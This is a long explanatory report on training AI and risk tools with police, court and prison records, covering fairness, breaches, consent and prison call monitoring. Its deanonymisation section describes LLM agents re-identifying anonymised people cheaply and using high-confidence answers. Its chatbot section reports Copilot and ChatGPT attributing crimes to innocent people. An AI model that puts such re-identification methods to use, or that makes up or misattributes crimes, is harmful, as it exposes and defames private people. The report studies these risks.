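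Setchi and colleagues write that they had too little police data to test many of their hypotheses, mainly because retention rules had required the forces to delete much of what the study needed. They recommend that forces keep anonymised copies for research, and they argue that pooling data from more forces would make police tools more stable and fairer to smaller groups.

The results for women support part of that argument. The study included about 25,600 women, of whom fewer than 500 had the outcome, and only about 70 of those would have been in the test data. The model's precision for women was 8.9% on the data used to build it and 4.5% on the test data. There are too few cases to say with confidence which figure is closer to the model's true precision for women. Data on more women would help, but the study had already drawn on the national caseload, so most of them would have to come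 from other years.

The opposing reading is that police went to great effort to share sensitive records and the ministry got no measurable improvement from them. If every disappointing result leads to a request for a larger sample, no result can count against collecting more data. One way to avoid this is to decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the intrusion and how many people's records it would take to detect it. By the same rough calculation as above, detecting a gain like the one from prison records would take police data on about 120,000 people, which would give a margin of ±0.003.

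Police data might also help with supervision, apart from any use in prediction. Probation staff told the researchers that regular updates on arrests, domestic callouts and weapon incidents would help them manage people already under supervision. Telling probation officers about recent events doesn't require training a model on years of old records.

The study's evidence on fairness is reassuring but limited. False positive rates were similar across five broad ethnic groups after the analysts adjusted for differences in conviction rates and other facts, such as age. But if police were more likely to catch members of one group, part of the difference in conviction rates would come from policing, and the adjustment would hide that part.

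### The Homicide Prediction Project

The study was called the Homicide Prediction Project until the ministry renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*.

The first name was misleading, since most of the offences the models predicted were not killings. The Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition* lists 58 offences that counted as "homicide", including wounding, arson that endangers life, and having a gun with intent to endanger life. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year but, by the analysts' estimate, more than 4,600 convictions under the wider definition. Widening it gave the models many more examples but mixed murder with much more common offences.

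There is also a dispute about whose records the ministry received. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that obtained the project's documents through freedom of information requests, says the data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses, missing people and people with safeguarding concerns. The agreement also included "health markers", such as addiction, self-harm and disability, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power".

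The Ministry of Justice gives a much narrower account of the project. In *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), its reply to one of the requests, the ministry wrote that the project covered people with at least one conviction before 2015 and a full risk assessment, and that the police data was only about those people. It added that the work was for research and would not affect anyone's journey through the justice system. Euronews (2025) reported the same position. Statewatch points out that the project's documents also mention "future operationalisation".

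The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a convicted person can also appear in police files as a victim, a witness or a missing person. Some of the agreement's categories may therefore describe the same people in different roles. But this overlap doesn't easily explain the difference in numbers. The study had police data on about 23,000 people from two forces, while the agreement with just one of those forces mentioned at least 100,000. The agreement may have set an upper limit that the force never reached, or the force may have sent a large extract and analysts then selected the people they needed. If it sent a large extract, the ministry would have handled the records of at least four people for every one it studied.

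The number of different victims in a person's criminal history was one of the 20 most important police variables. Counting them required records that distinguished one victim from another. None of the 20 variables was about health.

### From 7,000 defendants to 1.5 million cases

American researchers have long tested risk tools on the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. It covers about 7,000 people from Broward County, Florida, whom officials assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014.

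In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used data from one county to train a logistic regression on only two facts about each person, age and number of earlier convictions. It predicted reoffending with about 67% accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that could draw on up to 137 facts, was about 65% accurate. A comparison with one product in one county can't establish that extra facts about a person are useless, though critics of risk tools often cite it as evidence of that.

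Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) have since made it possible to re-examine the question with a much larger dataset, *WCLD*, of nearly 1.5 million criminal cases. They paid the Wisconsin Supreme Court $12,500 for a year's access to public court records, then linked each defendant's cases by name and date of birth to find out who had reoffended within two years.

| | COMPAS data | Wisconsin data |
|---|---|---|
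| Size | about 7,000 people | 1,476,967 cases |
| Area | 1 county | 72 counties |
| Years | 2013–2014 | 2000–2018 |
| Black | 3,175 | 333,036 |
| White | 2,103 | 964,922 |
| Hispanic | 509 | 101,607 |
| Asian | 31 | 13,540 |
| Native American | 11 | 63,862 |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 66.8% | 64.6% |

*Group sizes and accuracy as reported by Ash and colleagues, who took the COMPAS accuracy figure from an earlier paper.*

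Accuracy was no higher with about 200 times as many records. On the Wisconsin data, XGBoost did slightly better than logistic regression, at 65.9%, while a tool that predicted no one would reoffend would be right about 58% of the time. The two datasets differ in place, period and stage of the legal process, so the comparison between them isn't controlled, and prediction may be harder in Wisconsin.

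The Wisconsin models used only sex, type of offence, numbers of earlier cases, and age at judgment and at first offence, which is slightly more than Dressel and Farid's two facts. When Ash and colleagues added race and nine facts about the defendant's neighbourhood, XGBoost's accuracy improved only marginally. Similarly, in the British study, a measure of past offending and current age were among the three most useful variables for men. That study also suggests that two facts are too few to predict a rare outcome like serious violence, because the analysts needed about 40 to get the best performance.

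The larger dataset made unfairness much easier to detect. XGBoost wrongly flagged 33% of Native American defendants who did not reoffend (with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points), compared with 20% of Hispanic defendants who did not reoffend. No one could have found this gap in the COMPAS data, which had 11 Native Americans. The additional records were useful for testing, even though training on them did not remove the gap.

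The gap between Black and white defendants looks far smaller in Wisconsin. Logistic regression had a false positive rate of 17% for Black defendants and 15% for white defendants in the Wisconsin data, compared with 35% and 17% in the COMPAS data. The size of the dataset may not explain this, because the Wisconsin model also flagged relatively few people and missed 63% of those who reoffended. A model that rarely flags anyone has less room for a large gap in false positives.

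Ash and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly, using subsets of the Wisconsin data, and found that more training data did not necessarily make a model fairer. They also trained models on cases from different pairs of years and tested them all on the same cases. Models trained on older cases were much less fair, although they ranked defendants about as well overall. This is a reason for caution about keeping records longer, at least for training a tool for today's defendants. The British analysts wanted old records for a different reason, to allow a long follow-up.

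Adding data had mixed effects on fairness. In Wisconsin, neighbourhood data reduced the differences between Black and white defendants on all four measures the researchers used, but an earlier analysis of the COMPAS data had found the opposite. Including race made the Wisconsin models less fair, though the researchers caution that this may not hold elsewhere. Developers therefore can't assume that data that improved fairness in one place will improve it in another.

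The Wisconsin labels still miss crimes that never led to a conviction and crimes in other states. Ash and colleagues also had no prison records, so they couldn't tell how long people had been free to reoffend. They treated the outcome as unknown for most people with sentences over 180 days, which left 13% of Black defendants' cases without an outcome, compared with 7% of white defendants' cases.

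With so many cases, the researchers could add a separate label for violent reoffending. But the records contained about 45,000 different charge descriptions, too many to sort by hand, so they used the language model GPT-4 to classify which ones were violent. It sometimes classified the same charge differently when given it again, and the researchers had no correct answers to measure its accuracy against.

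### A database of most of a city

Few local datasets are as broad as Bristol's Think Family Database, which the city council and Avon and Somerset Police launched in 2016. It holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) puts this at over 90% of the city's population, but the share of current residents covered is less certain because the records include former residents.

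Officials built at least three predictive models on the database. One estimated a child's risk of sexual exploitation, another estimated the risk of criminal exploitation, and the third estimates the risk that a young person will end up out of education, work and training. IICSA's *Predictive analytics*, part of a national inquiry into child sexual abuse, reports that the sexual exploitation model drew on 35 datasets about children. These included school, housing, welfare and police records and mental health information. A children's charity also supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, so that the model could be used to look for similar children.

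There is little evidence that the exploitation models worked. The council shut both down in May 2023 after concluding that they were "not fit for operational use", The Bristol Cable (2026) reported. The fullest account, Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, describes an independent review by the non-profit Social Finance. The review found the database useful to child protection staff but called the risk scores the project's "weakest element". The reviewers could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or a list of the variables.

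The history of the sexual exploitation model offers some support for using broad data. It first combined police and council records. Later, the police wanted one model for all five council areas they cover, but failed to reach data-sharing agreements with the other councils, so they rebuilt it with police data alone. Bristol's staff noticed a sudden drop in quality. Children they considered vulnerable stopped appearing in the results, and some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than people who had committed burglaries.

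Removing the council's data apparently made the model worse, though the evidence for this is staff impressions. Gary Davies, who ran the project for the council, recalled that most of the children given the highest scores by the broader version were already working with social workers. "Most of the output told you what you already knew," he said. A model like that could do well in a test of accuracy without leading staff to any child they would otherwise have missed.

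The police also built many models, and gave Wilding and Burgess performance data for 13 of them. The auditing firm Eticas reviewed the data and found that most of the models had low precision. In one model for predicting burglars, precision stayed below 10% for more than three years, though the force says it never deployed that model. Low precision alone doesn't prove a model is useless. The ministry's model for women had a precision of only 4.5% in the test data, but that was more than twice the base rate. Judging the burglary model in the same way would require knowing how common burglary was among the people it scored.

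The force's Offender Management App, designed to hold data on around 300,000 people, has much higher precision. In the force's latest audit, about three in four of the people the app flagged as likely offenders did offend, but it flagged only one in three of those who offended.

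## What can happen to people whose records are used for training?

Two police forces had to send the Ministry of Justice copies of their records so it could test whether police data helps to predict violence. Training on police or court records usually starts with copying them to another place, where other people can open them and the copy can leak. The model may also retain details about people in the records, or attach one person's crimes to somebody else's name. Harm to people who were never in the training data is a separate problem, because deleting someone else's record wouldn't help them.

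### Breaches and misuse by staff

In March 2026 a hacker claimed to have stolen more than 8 million confidential tips from P3 Global Intel, an American company that handles messages to police hotlines (Satter 2026, *Hacker says they compromised millions of confidential police tips*). The records ran from February 1987 to November 2025, according to SC Media's *Massive Crime Stoppers informant breach compromises over 8.3M records*. The company advertised anonymity "at all times", but the records reportedly included an internal page where its customers could ask for a tipster's IP address. Straight Arrow News' *Millions of 'anonymous' crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* quotes a Californian who had informed on a family with ties to a drug cartel and begged police not to reveal that anyone had tipped them off.

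P3's system was in daily use and wasn't a training set, but a training set copied from it would have held the same tips. Keeping records longer also puts more of them at risk. The oldest tips were almost 40 years old when the hacker took them.

Much smaller thefts can also expose many people. Flock Safety sells cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars. Hackers extracted 1.6 million images from one stolen camera, according to *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The expert said the company's cloud network had not been breached.

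People can misuse a system they have permission to use. For Privacy International's *Dangerous data*, researchers from that group and Rights & Security International examined more than 130 American civil lawsuits with evidence that police had misused large datasets. One plaintiff, the Minnesota television presenter Alix Kendall, learned that police officers and other government employees had looked up her driver's licence information nearly 4,000 times. Lawsuits can't show how common such misuse is. The two sides also often disputed what had happened, so the researchers relied where they could on facts that both accepted.

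Many similar cases involve license plate readers. *Officers accused of turning Flock network into a women-stalking tool* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) cites police and court records in which at least 50 American officers were accused of or charged with using the readers to track women they knew. In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly tracked his partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. The tracking was discovered only because the victims looked up their own plates on a website that collects search logs, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

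The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing several cities over their cameras, also obtained logs from Norfolk, Virginia. It found that three stated reasons ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anybody noticing. Flock has since made several privacy and security changes in response to police misuse, according to Silva's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026). In Britain, seven Metropolitan Police officers looked up the data of Sarah Everard, a murder victim, according to Rights & Security International's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. An investigation found all seven guilty of gross misconduct.

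These officers used live police systems, which at least log each search. Training can remove that check, because an analyst may work from a bulk extract on another computer. The police system doesn't log searches of the extract, and whether anything else does depends on how the analyst's employer set up the project.

### The people who label footage

Image models often learn from examples that people have viewed and labelled. Flock hired freelancers through Upwork, some of them in the Philippines, to review and classify footage that included people and vehicles in the United States. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported this after Flock accidentally exposed its training instructions and a panel for tracking the labellers' work.

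Unlike the exposures above, this one happened because a company was training a model. Flock's cameras scan every vehicle that passes, so most people in the footage are not suspects, and they are unlikely to expect a freelancer abroad to look at them. A police force's own vetting and discipline may therefore not cover everyone who sees what its cameras record, though access isn't proof that any labeller misused the images.

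### Working out whom a record describes

Agencies often replace names with codes before they share data for research. Suppose a researcher receives such a dataset that includes Daniel's row, and somebody wants to find it. The counts in this example are invented.

| What the searcher knows | People in the data who match |
|---|---|
| Sentenced in Birmingham that year | 10,000 |
| For robbery | 300 |
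| Aged 23 | 20 |
| On 14 March | usually 1 |

If courts sit 250 days a year, the chance that none of the other 19 was sentenced on the same day as Daniel is (249/250)¹⁹, or about 93%. A local newspaper's report of the sentencing would typically give all four facts along with his name. Anyone who matches the report to the dataset can read the rest of his row, which might include details the newspaper never published, such as what he told a probation officer about drugs, debts or his family.

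A few details are enough to single out most people in a real population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results. Postcode area, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans, and four points in place and time singled out 95% of people in mobile phone data. Plate reader records also consist of places and times, so they could identify people in the same way.

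Court decisions are harder to anonymise than tables because they recount events. Replacing names with "[party 1]" and "[party 2]" prevents a search by name, but readers may still recognise people from the facts (*Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles*, 2025). A German research project aims to automatically anonymise the country's court verdicts, which number up to 1.5 million a year. The project's slides, Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Deanonymisation risk of unstructured text* (2025), warn that even initials leak information and that the remaining risk of identification is difficult to measure because controlled experiments are almost impossible.

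Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk*, tested whether language models could name the people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of Switzerland's highest court. Only the court knew the answers, so it checked the plausible guesses. The models identified one person. The researchers then matched seven rulings to press coverage by hand and let GPT-4 search about 1,700 news articles, many of them irrelevant. GPT-4 got at least part of the right name in five of the seven cases, and the full name in one.

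Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now". That conclusion was reasonable in 2023, but the second experiment suggested why it might not last. Without the news articles, no model had correctly named anyone in the seven rulings. The researchers attributed the poor result on the full set of rulings mostly to the models' limits, since most of them were small, could take in only short texts and had not been trained to follow instructions. Today's AI agents no longer have those limits, and they can look for news articles themselves.

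The recent evidence comes from other kinds of text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI tools with web search to link six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues removed the identifying details of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their professional profiles, then asked an agent to find the users again. The agent correctly named 226 and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

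*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, so every correct answer was known. The best five set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. The models' confidence labels were also fairly reliable. Of all the names the six strongest set-ups proposed, 18% to 45% were correct, but of the names they labelled high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker could therefore use only the high-confidence answers.

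None of these three tests used court records, and everyone in them had published work or web pages that an agent could find. The amount written about defendants varies much more. A murder trial may produce dozens of articles, while an ordinary shoplifting case may produce none, leaving an agent little to match against the record. But an attempt costs only $1 to $4, so trying all 7,673 Swiss rulings would cost roughly $8,000 to $31,000.

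People have been recognised from such rulings without AI. Nyffenegger and colleagues cite at least 18 name-change requests in Switzerland over about a decade, following the re-identification of convicted people. Re-identification by language models has so far been shown mostly in experiments. Wrong answers also matter, perhaps more here than in the experiments, because misnaming a forum user is mostly harmless, while misnaming an anonymous defendant blames a stranger for a crime.

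### What a trained model retains

Suppose the dataset is deleted once training is over. Whether anything about Daniel survives depends a great deal on the type of model.

A risk tool based on logistic regression has only a few dozen weights, too few to store the records of everyone on a national probation caseload. Each person also has little effect on the scores. For example, a simple tool might give everyone the past reconviction rate of similar people. If Daniel is one of 30 people reconvicted out of 100, the tool gives a risk of 30%. Without him, the figure is 29 out of 99, or 29.3%. With 10,000 similar people, removing him changes the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

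Small groups are the exception because a decision tree can split its training data so finely that one branch contains a single person, such as the only woman over 70 convicted of arson. Anyone who can inspect the tree and knows she was in the data can see whether she reoffended. Such a leak is easy to construct in theory, and developers can prevent it by requiring a minimum number of people in each branch.

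Language models have billions of parameters and learn by predicting text, so they have enough room to store particular passages from their training data. This is called memorisation, and someone can sometimes extract a memorised passage, for instance by giving the model the beginning of a document and asking it to continue. The more often a passage appears in the training text, the more likely a model is to memorise it.

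Wen and Li recently measured something close to memorisation. They switched off web search and gave the same interviews to three models whose parameters anyone can download. From their training alone, the models still named the right person in 15% to 28% of cases. One of them, Kimi K3, gave high-confidence answers for about 12% of the interviews, and more than 93% of those answers were correct. DeepSeek-V4 Flash was much less reliable. Its answers with the highest confidence label were 99% correct with search and 55% correct without it.

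This differs somewhat from extracting a document because the models had to combine clues in an interview with facts from their training data, and the people had described themselves publicly online. The Swiss experiment gives an idea of how much such publicity matters. When Nyffenegger and colleagues removed the names from long Wikipedia biographies, GPT-4's top five guesses included at least part of the right name 71% of the time. On the 50 rulings where other models had made the most plausible guesses, GPT-4 consistently answered that the person was not in the text. The researchers suspected that its privacy training contributed to this, so the refusals don't show how much it had retained.

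Someone like Daniel is probably at greater risk from a small project that trains a model repeatedly on a few thousand case files than from a very large model whose training data includes one newspaper report about him. His address or his mother's name might appear on dozens of pages in those files, and the small model's users would know what to ask. A leak is therefore plausible, but the measurements above come from models trained on public text, so they don't show how often it would happen with police files.

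### When a court seals a record after training

In many legal systems, courts can seal or expunge some criminal records so that most people can no longer see them. Such an order closes the official file, but it does not by itself change a spreadsheet that a university downloaded two years earlier, a model trained on that spreadsheet, or a second model built from the first.

The same problem arises when a record is corrected. Privacy International describes Cornell McKay, a Missouri man who was sentenced to 12 years and detained for three before a court overturned his conviction. A dataset compiled during those years would label him as guilty. One wrong label would hardly affect a risk tool, as the arithmetic above shows, but a language model trained on reports of his conviction might repeat them long after the official record had changed.

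A German dispute shows that copies of a record can cause problems even when no model is involved. A court published a decision without anonymising it properly, and Openjur, a free database of judgments, copied it. The person concerned sued Openjur, but according to heise online's *Anonymization error*, the Hamburg Regional Court decided that third parties should not be liable for passing on a court's mistake, at least when they do so for journalistic purposes. The person had to deal with two publishers instead of one. With a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, nobody knows how many copies exist or who has them.

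Deleting a person's record can even reveal something about them. The tool that rated Daniel's group at 30% based that figure on 100 people. If the developers remove him and publish a new version that gives 29.3%, anyone who knows that only his record was removed can work out that he had been reconvicted, because otherwise the new figure would be 30 out of 99, or 30.3%. This risk is unusual because it requires small groups and precise published figures, but developers still need to take some care when deleting records on request.

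Models certainly last longer than the records they were trained on, but it is less well established that this harms people. There seems to be no well-documented case of a model reproducing a sealed conviction from its parameters. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because a chatbot that mentions an old conviction may have found it on the web.

### Wrong records

In *The problem with criminal records*, Lageson and Stewart compared official state reports for 101 people with two commercial background checks on each person. One check came from a federally regulated company of the sort that employers and landlords use, and the other came from an unregulated provider, such as a "people search" website.

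| Background check | At least one charge the person did not have | At least one real charge missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated | 60% | 90% |
| Unregulated | 50% | 92% |

*Share of participants with each kind of error, from Lageson and Stewart.*

These percentages count people with at least one error, so a person with one bad entry counts the same as a person with ten. The study had only 101 participants, all from New Jersey, and each of the first two percentages has a margin of error of about ten points. The comparison also treats the state's report as correct. Even so, the error rates are far too high to be explained by the small sample. According to HR Dive, participants said in interviews that errors had limited their access to jobs, education and housing.

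The University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* explains that some errors come from mismatched data. This can happen when records are matched without fingerprints. If a state has 2,000 men with the same name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, about one in ten shares a birth date with another. A company that matches records on name and date of birth would merge some of their histories. The Wisconsin dataset also links cases by name and date of birth, though Lageson and Stewart's error rates can't simply be applied to it.

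Official records contain mistakes, and AI may add more. In an Indiana case about a fatal drug sale, a judge noticed errors in the official transcript that appeared to come from AI transcription software, according to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*.

The harm an error does to someone depends on how the record is used. In a training set, a false robbery conviction on Daniel's record is one wrong example among thousands, and he would probably never feel its effect. If a tool uses the same false conviction to calculate his score, it could move him from "low" to "high". If an officer reads it on a screen during a traffic stop, the result can be worse. Privacy International describes Robert Tolan, a Black man who was shot in the chest after an error in a licence plate lookup sent an automatic alert to police. Many errors of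 the same kind do matter in training, because a model learns a false pattern from them, but they then mostly harm the people it scores.

### When a chatbot blames the wrong person

Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on trials for German newspapers. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot, to see what came up about his articles. Its output described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler of the bereaved. These descriptions all came from defendants in cases he had covered, as heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reported.

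In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne offers a likely explanation for why Copilot attributed real crimes to the wrong person. Thorne, who had no access to the training data, presumes that the model learned to associate Bernklau's name with abuse and fraud because it appeared at the top of many articles about those crimes. Copilot can also search the web, so it may instead have found the articles when Bernklau asked his question and misread them.

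Microsoft then blocked the false answer. Thorne describes an automatic reply stating that Bernklau was not guilty of any of the accusations. But according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, Microsoft's attempts to remove the claims worked only temporarily, and Copilot had also given out his contact details.

Records from the criminal legal system are prone to this kind of confusion because one file usually names many people. Daniel's file names the woman he robbed, a shopkeeper, his mother, two lawyers and several officers. A model that learns to link a name to a crime, but not the person's role in it, could wrongly identify any of them as the robber. Heise online also warned that the problem could affect lawyers and judges.

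The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen looks similar but probably has a different cause. According to a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed in 2025, ChatGPT told Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. No such crime had occurred, and Holmen had not reported on one. No record of him as an offender can explain the answer, so keeping criminal records out of the training data would not reliably have prevented it. Removing or correcting records might help someone in Bernklau's position, but protecting someone in Holmen's position requires keeping the chatbot from making up crimes.

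### Harm to people outside the training data

Most of the harms so far fall on people named in the records, but a risk tool's mistakes affect the people it scores. A man whom the ministry's violence model wrongly flags may have no records in its training data. Daniel could be affected in both ways if his reconviction helps to train a tool that later scores him and thousands of strangers.

Protecting one group doesn't necessarily protect the other. An agency could store its data perfectly, remove every name and still use it to build a tool that keeps the wrong people in prison. It could also lose data in a breach from a research project that never affects any decisions. If Daniel could opt out by withdrawing his record, he would be a little safer from exposure, but the tool would score him and everyone else almost exactly as before.

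### Aren't court records already public?

Daniel may lose some protection when a developer trains a model on facts about his trial, even if those facts are public. In countries with open courts, anybody could always attend the trial or read about it in the newspaper, but public facts can still be hard to find. American lawyers call the protection that comes from this difficulty "practical obscurity".

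| | Paper file | Searchable database | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding Daniel | Visit the right courthouse and ask for his case | Type his name | Ask about him, or describe the case |
| Finding everyone with a similar record | Read every file | Run one search | Unreliable from memory, but an agent can work through the files |
| What the reader gets | The document | The document or an extract | New text, possibly wrong and without a source |
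| Correcting or sealing it | Change one file | Change the database and every copy | Retrain the model or block certain answers |
| Evidence of who looked | Perhaps a request slip | A search log, if anyone reads it | The provider's logs, or nothing for a downloaded model |

Moving records from paper to a database probably makes the biggest difference to how easily people can find them. Privacy International says that information that used to require a trip to the archives is now available at the touch of a button. A trained model is in some ways worse than a database for looking up Daniel, since it may have retained nothing about him. But it can also connect a description to a name, and it can introduce errors that are hard to trace and harder to correct.

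Lermen and colleagues similarly argue that people with anonymous accounts can no longer count on the effort of finding publicly available information to keep it private. Their agents used the same clues a skilled investigator would have noticed, but did the work in minutes for a few dollars.

The objection has some force when a newspaper's website already carries Daniel's name and conviction, because training on a public judgment that contains the same facts exposes him to little that a search engine doesn't. It has less force for the Swiss rulings, which are public only on the understanding that readers won't learn who the people in them are. It doesn't apply to most of the records in Daniel's file. His custody photograph, his answers to the probation officer and the recordings of his calls to his mother have never been public.

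## Can people under arrest or in prison consent to this use?

Asking Daniel before training a model on his photograph or his phone calls may not be enough to respect his privacy. A "yes" from someone in a cell may mean very little, and many other people in his file would need to agree too.

### What valid consent needs

Consent is valid only if a person knows what they are agreeing to, can refuse without suffering for it, and can change their mind later. Often none of these conditions is met for records in the criminal legal system.

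| Record | Does the person know about training? | Can they refuse? | Can they withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest photograph | Often not, since police may only think of it years later | Not the photograph itself | They can sometimes apply for deletion, but copies may remain |
| Body camera recording | A passer-by may not even notice the camera | Only by walking away, if they can | They would first have to find out that the footage exists |
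| Victim's statement | Police could explain it at the time | Yes in principle, but the victim needs their help | Not from the case file, but possibly from a training set |
| Child's record | It depends on the child's age and who explains | An adult usually decides | The child may object only after growing up |
| Prison call | A notice of recording may not mention training | Often only by giving up the call | Only if the phone company or prison offers a way |

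Police in England and Wales may photograph someone in custody without consent, but they could still ask separately for permission to train a model on the photograph, and respect the answer. However, a man waiting to hear whether he will get bail may agree because he thinks refusing would look bad. Asking after the case has ended would be fairer, but many people would be hard to find by then.

Relying on consent would also change the data. Suppose a prison service asks 1,000 people for permission as they leave, and courts later reconvict 300 of them. If 40% of those 300 had agreed, and 70% of the other 700, the dataset would contain 610 people, 120 of them reconvicted. The recorded reconviction rate would be about 20% instead of 30%, and a risk tool trained on this data would underestimate everybody's risk. A face recognition model would avoid this error because it doesn't estimate rates,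 but a group that distrusts the police might refuse so often that developers would have too few of its faces.

### Victims, children and other people in the file

The woman Daniel robbed chose to call the police, but that doesn't mean she agreed to help train a model. Of the five people in the table, she could probably give the most meaningful consent. She is free, she can take advice, and someone outside the investigation could ask her. That person would have to convince her that refusing won't affect how hard the police work on her case. If victims came to believe it would, some might stop reporting crimes.

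Her consent would cover only herself. Her statement also describes Daniel and perhaps a friend who was with her, just as Daniel's answers to the probation officer describe his family. Requiring everyone's agreement would exclude most files. If a file names ten people and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, all ten will agree for only about 11% of such files. Developers could delete references to the people who refuse, but a statement about a robbery doesn't make much sense if it leaves out the robber.

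A parent normally decides for a young child, but in the cases that produce the most sensitive records, the parent may be the suspect. A council that has taken over the parent's role may itself want to use the data. Bristol's model of sexual exploitation used a charity's anonymised records of about 1,000 abused children, few of whom could have understood what a predictive model was. American research rules generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. But a 12-year-old who agrees may feel differently at 20, so a way to withdraw matters more for children than for adults.

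### Securus and the recorded prison calls

Securus Technologies provides phone and video calls in American prisons and jails. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that the company began building AI tools from its recorded calls in 2023. It trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was working on others for particular states and counties. Scripps News reported that the tools had by then been in early use for about a year, though Securus would not say where.

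Investigators can use the tools on randomly chosen conversations or on those of people they suspect. The model analyses calls, texts and emails and flags passages for human agents, who decide what to pass on. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, said the aim was to detect when crimes "are being thought about or contemplated". He also said the company's monitoring had helped to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity and to identify staff who smuggled contraband. But Securus did not give MIT Technology Review an example of a case that the new AI models had uncovered, so these successes may have come from older methods, such as searching for keywords or listening to a suspect's calls.

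Callers knew that Securus was recording them, but they probably did not know that it might use the recordings to train AI, as Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model From Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* points out. Bianca Tylek, who runs the campaign group Worth Rises, called this "coercive consent", arguing that prisoners have no other way to communicate with their families. This is a slight overstatement because prisoners can usually write letters and receive visits, though staff can read most letters and a visit may take a family all day. Tylek also objected that prisoners in most states pay for the calls from which Securus collects their data.

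Securus replied that it trains on calls to find broad patterns, not to target individuals, and that prisons set the rules on recording. It did not directly say whether prisoners could opt out of training. The reply may be accurate about training, but it doesn't address what callers agreed to, and the finished model flags particular conversations for investigators. An opt-out would also be a fairly mild demand, because prisons could still record every call for security while Securus trained only on calls between people who had not objected.

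American courts have disagreed about wiretapping and eavesdropping claims over the use of AI on ordinary business calls. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a wiretapping claim over an AI phone service for dental clinics. The court considered using call data to refine the AI at least incidental to providing the service, according to Inside Class Actions, a legal blog. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes other federal courts that let eavesdropping claims over undisclosed AI analysis proceed. None of these callers was in prison, and most could have chosen another business.

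### Relatives and lawyers on the line

Daniel's mother's voice is also on the recordings. She can hang up when she hears the notice, but then she can't speak to her son. She also can't agree on behalf of a grandchild who takes the phone.

Newer products make more use of relatives' voices. In July 2026 LEO Technologies, another Texas company, began selling a system that identifies who is speaking on prison calls. Its main stated purpose is to catch prisoners who use someone else's PIN. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) compares the company's press release with its product page. In the press release, the company promises that qualified staff will review every finding. On the product page, it invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for a match. Such a search could identify a prisoner's relatives as easily as the prisoner.

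US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which holds people for immigration cases rather than crimes, wants something similar. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reported that the agency had asked companies about building voice profiles from millions of archived calls, including profiles of the people detainees spoke to outside. ICE had not specified how long it would keep the profiles. A relative who heard a recording notice years ago and stayed on the line could not have been agreeing to a voice profile.

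Lawyers' calls with clients should be easier to protect, because they are confidential and phone systems can exempt lawyers' numbers from recording. The exemption doesn't always work. In 2015 The Intercept obtained a leaked set of Securus call records and found at least 14,000 recorded calls to lawyers. More recently, the Legal Aid Society's *LAS Suit* announced a case against New York's prison department over surveillance of calls to a legal helpline. The organisation says this surveillance prevents prisoners and their lawyers from communicating honestly. Nobody has shown that confidential calls ended up in Securus's training data.

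### Who pays for the monitoring

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits what companies can charge for prison calls. In 2024 it based the limits on only two of seven categories of security costs, and left out call recording, call monitoring and voice identification. Prisons that wanted those services would mostly have had to pay for them. In October 2025 the commission reversed this by two votes to one. Its new interim limits include every security cost the companies reported, and companies had to comply from 6 April 2026.

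Companies reported $569.9 million in security costs, 34.4% of all their reported costs, according to the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025). According to Equal Justice Initiative's *FCC Raises Phone Rate Caps, Increasing Burden on Poor Families*, the new rate limits are up to 83% higher than those of 2024, and companies can add up to two cents a minute for the prisons' own expenses. Worth Rises (2025) estimated that the new limits would save families at least $215 million less each year than the 2024 limits.

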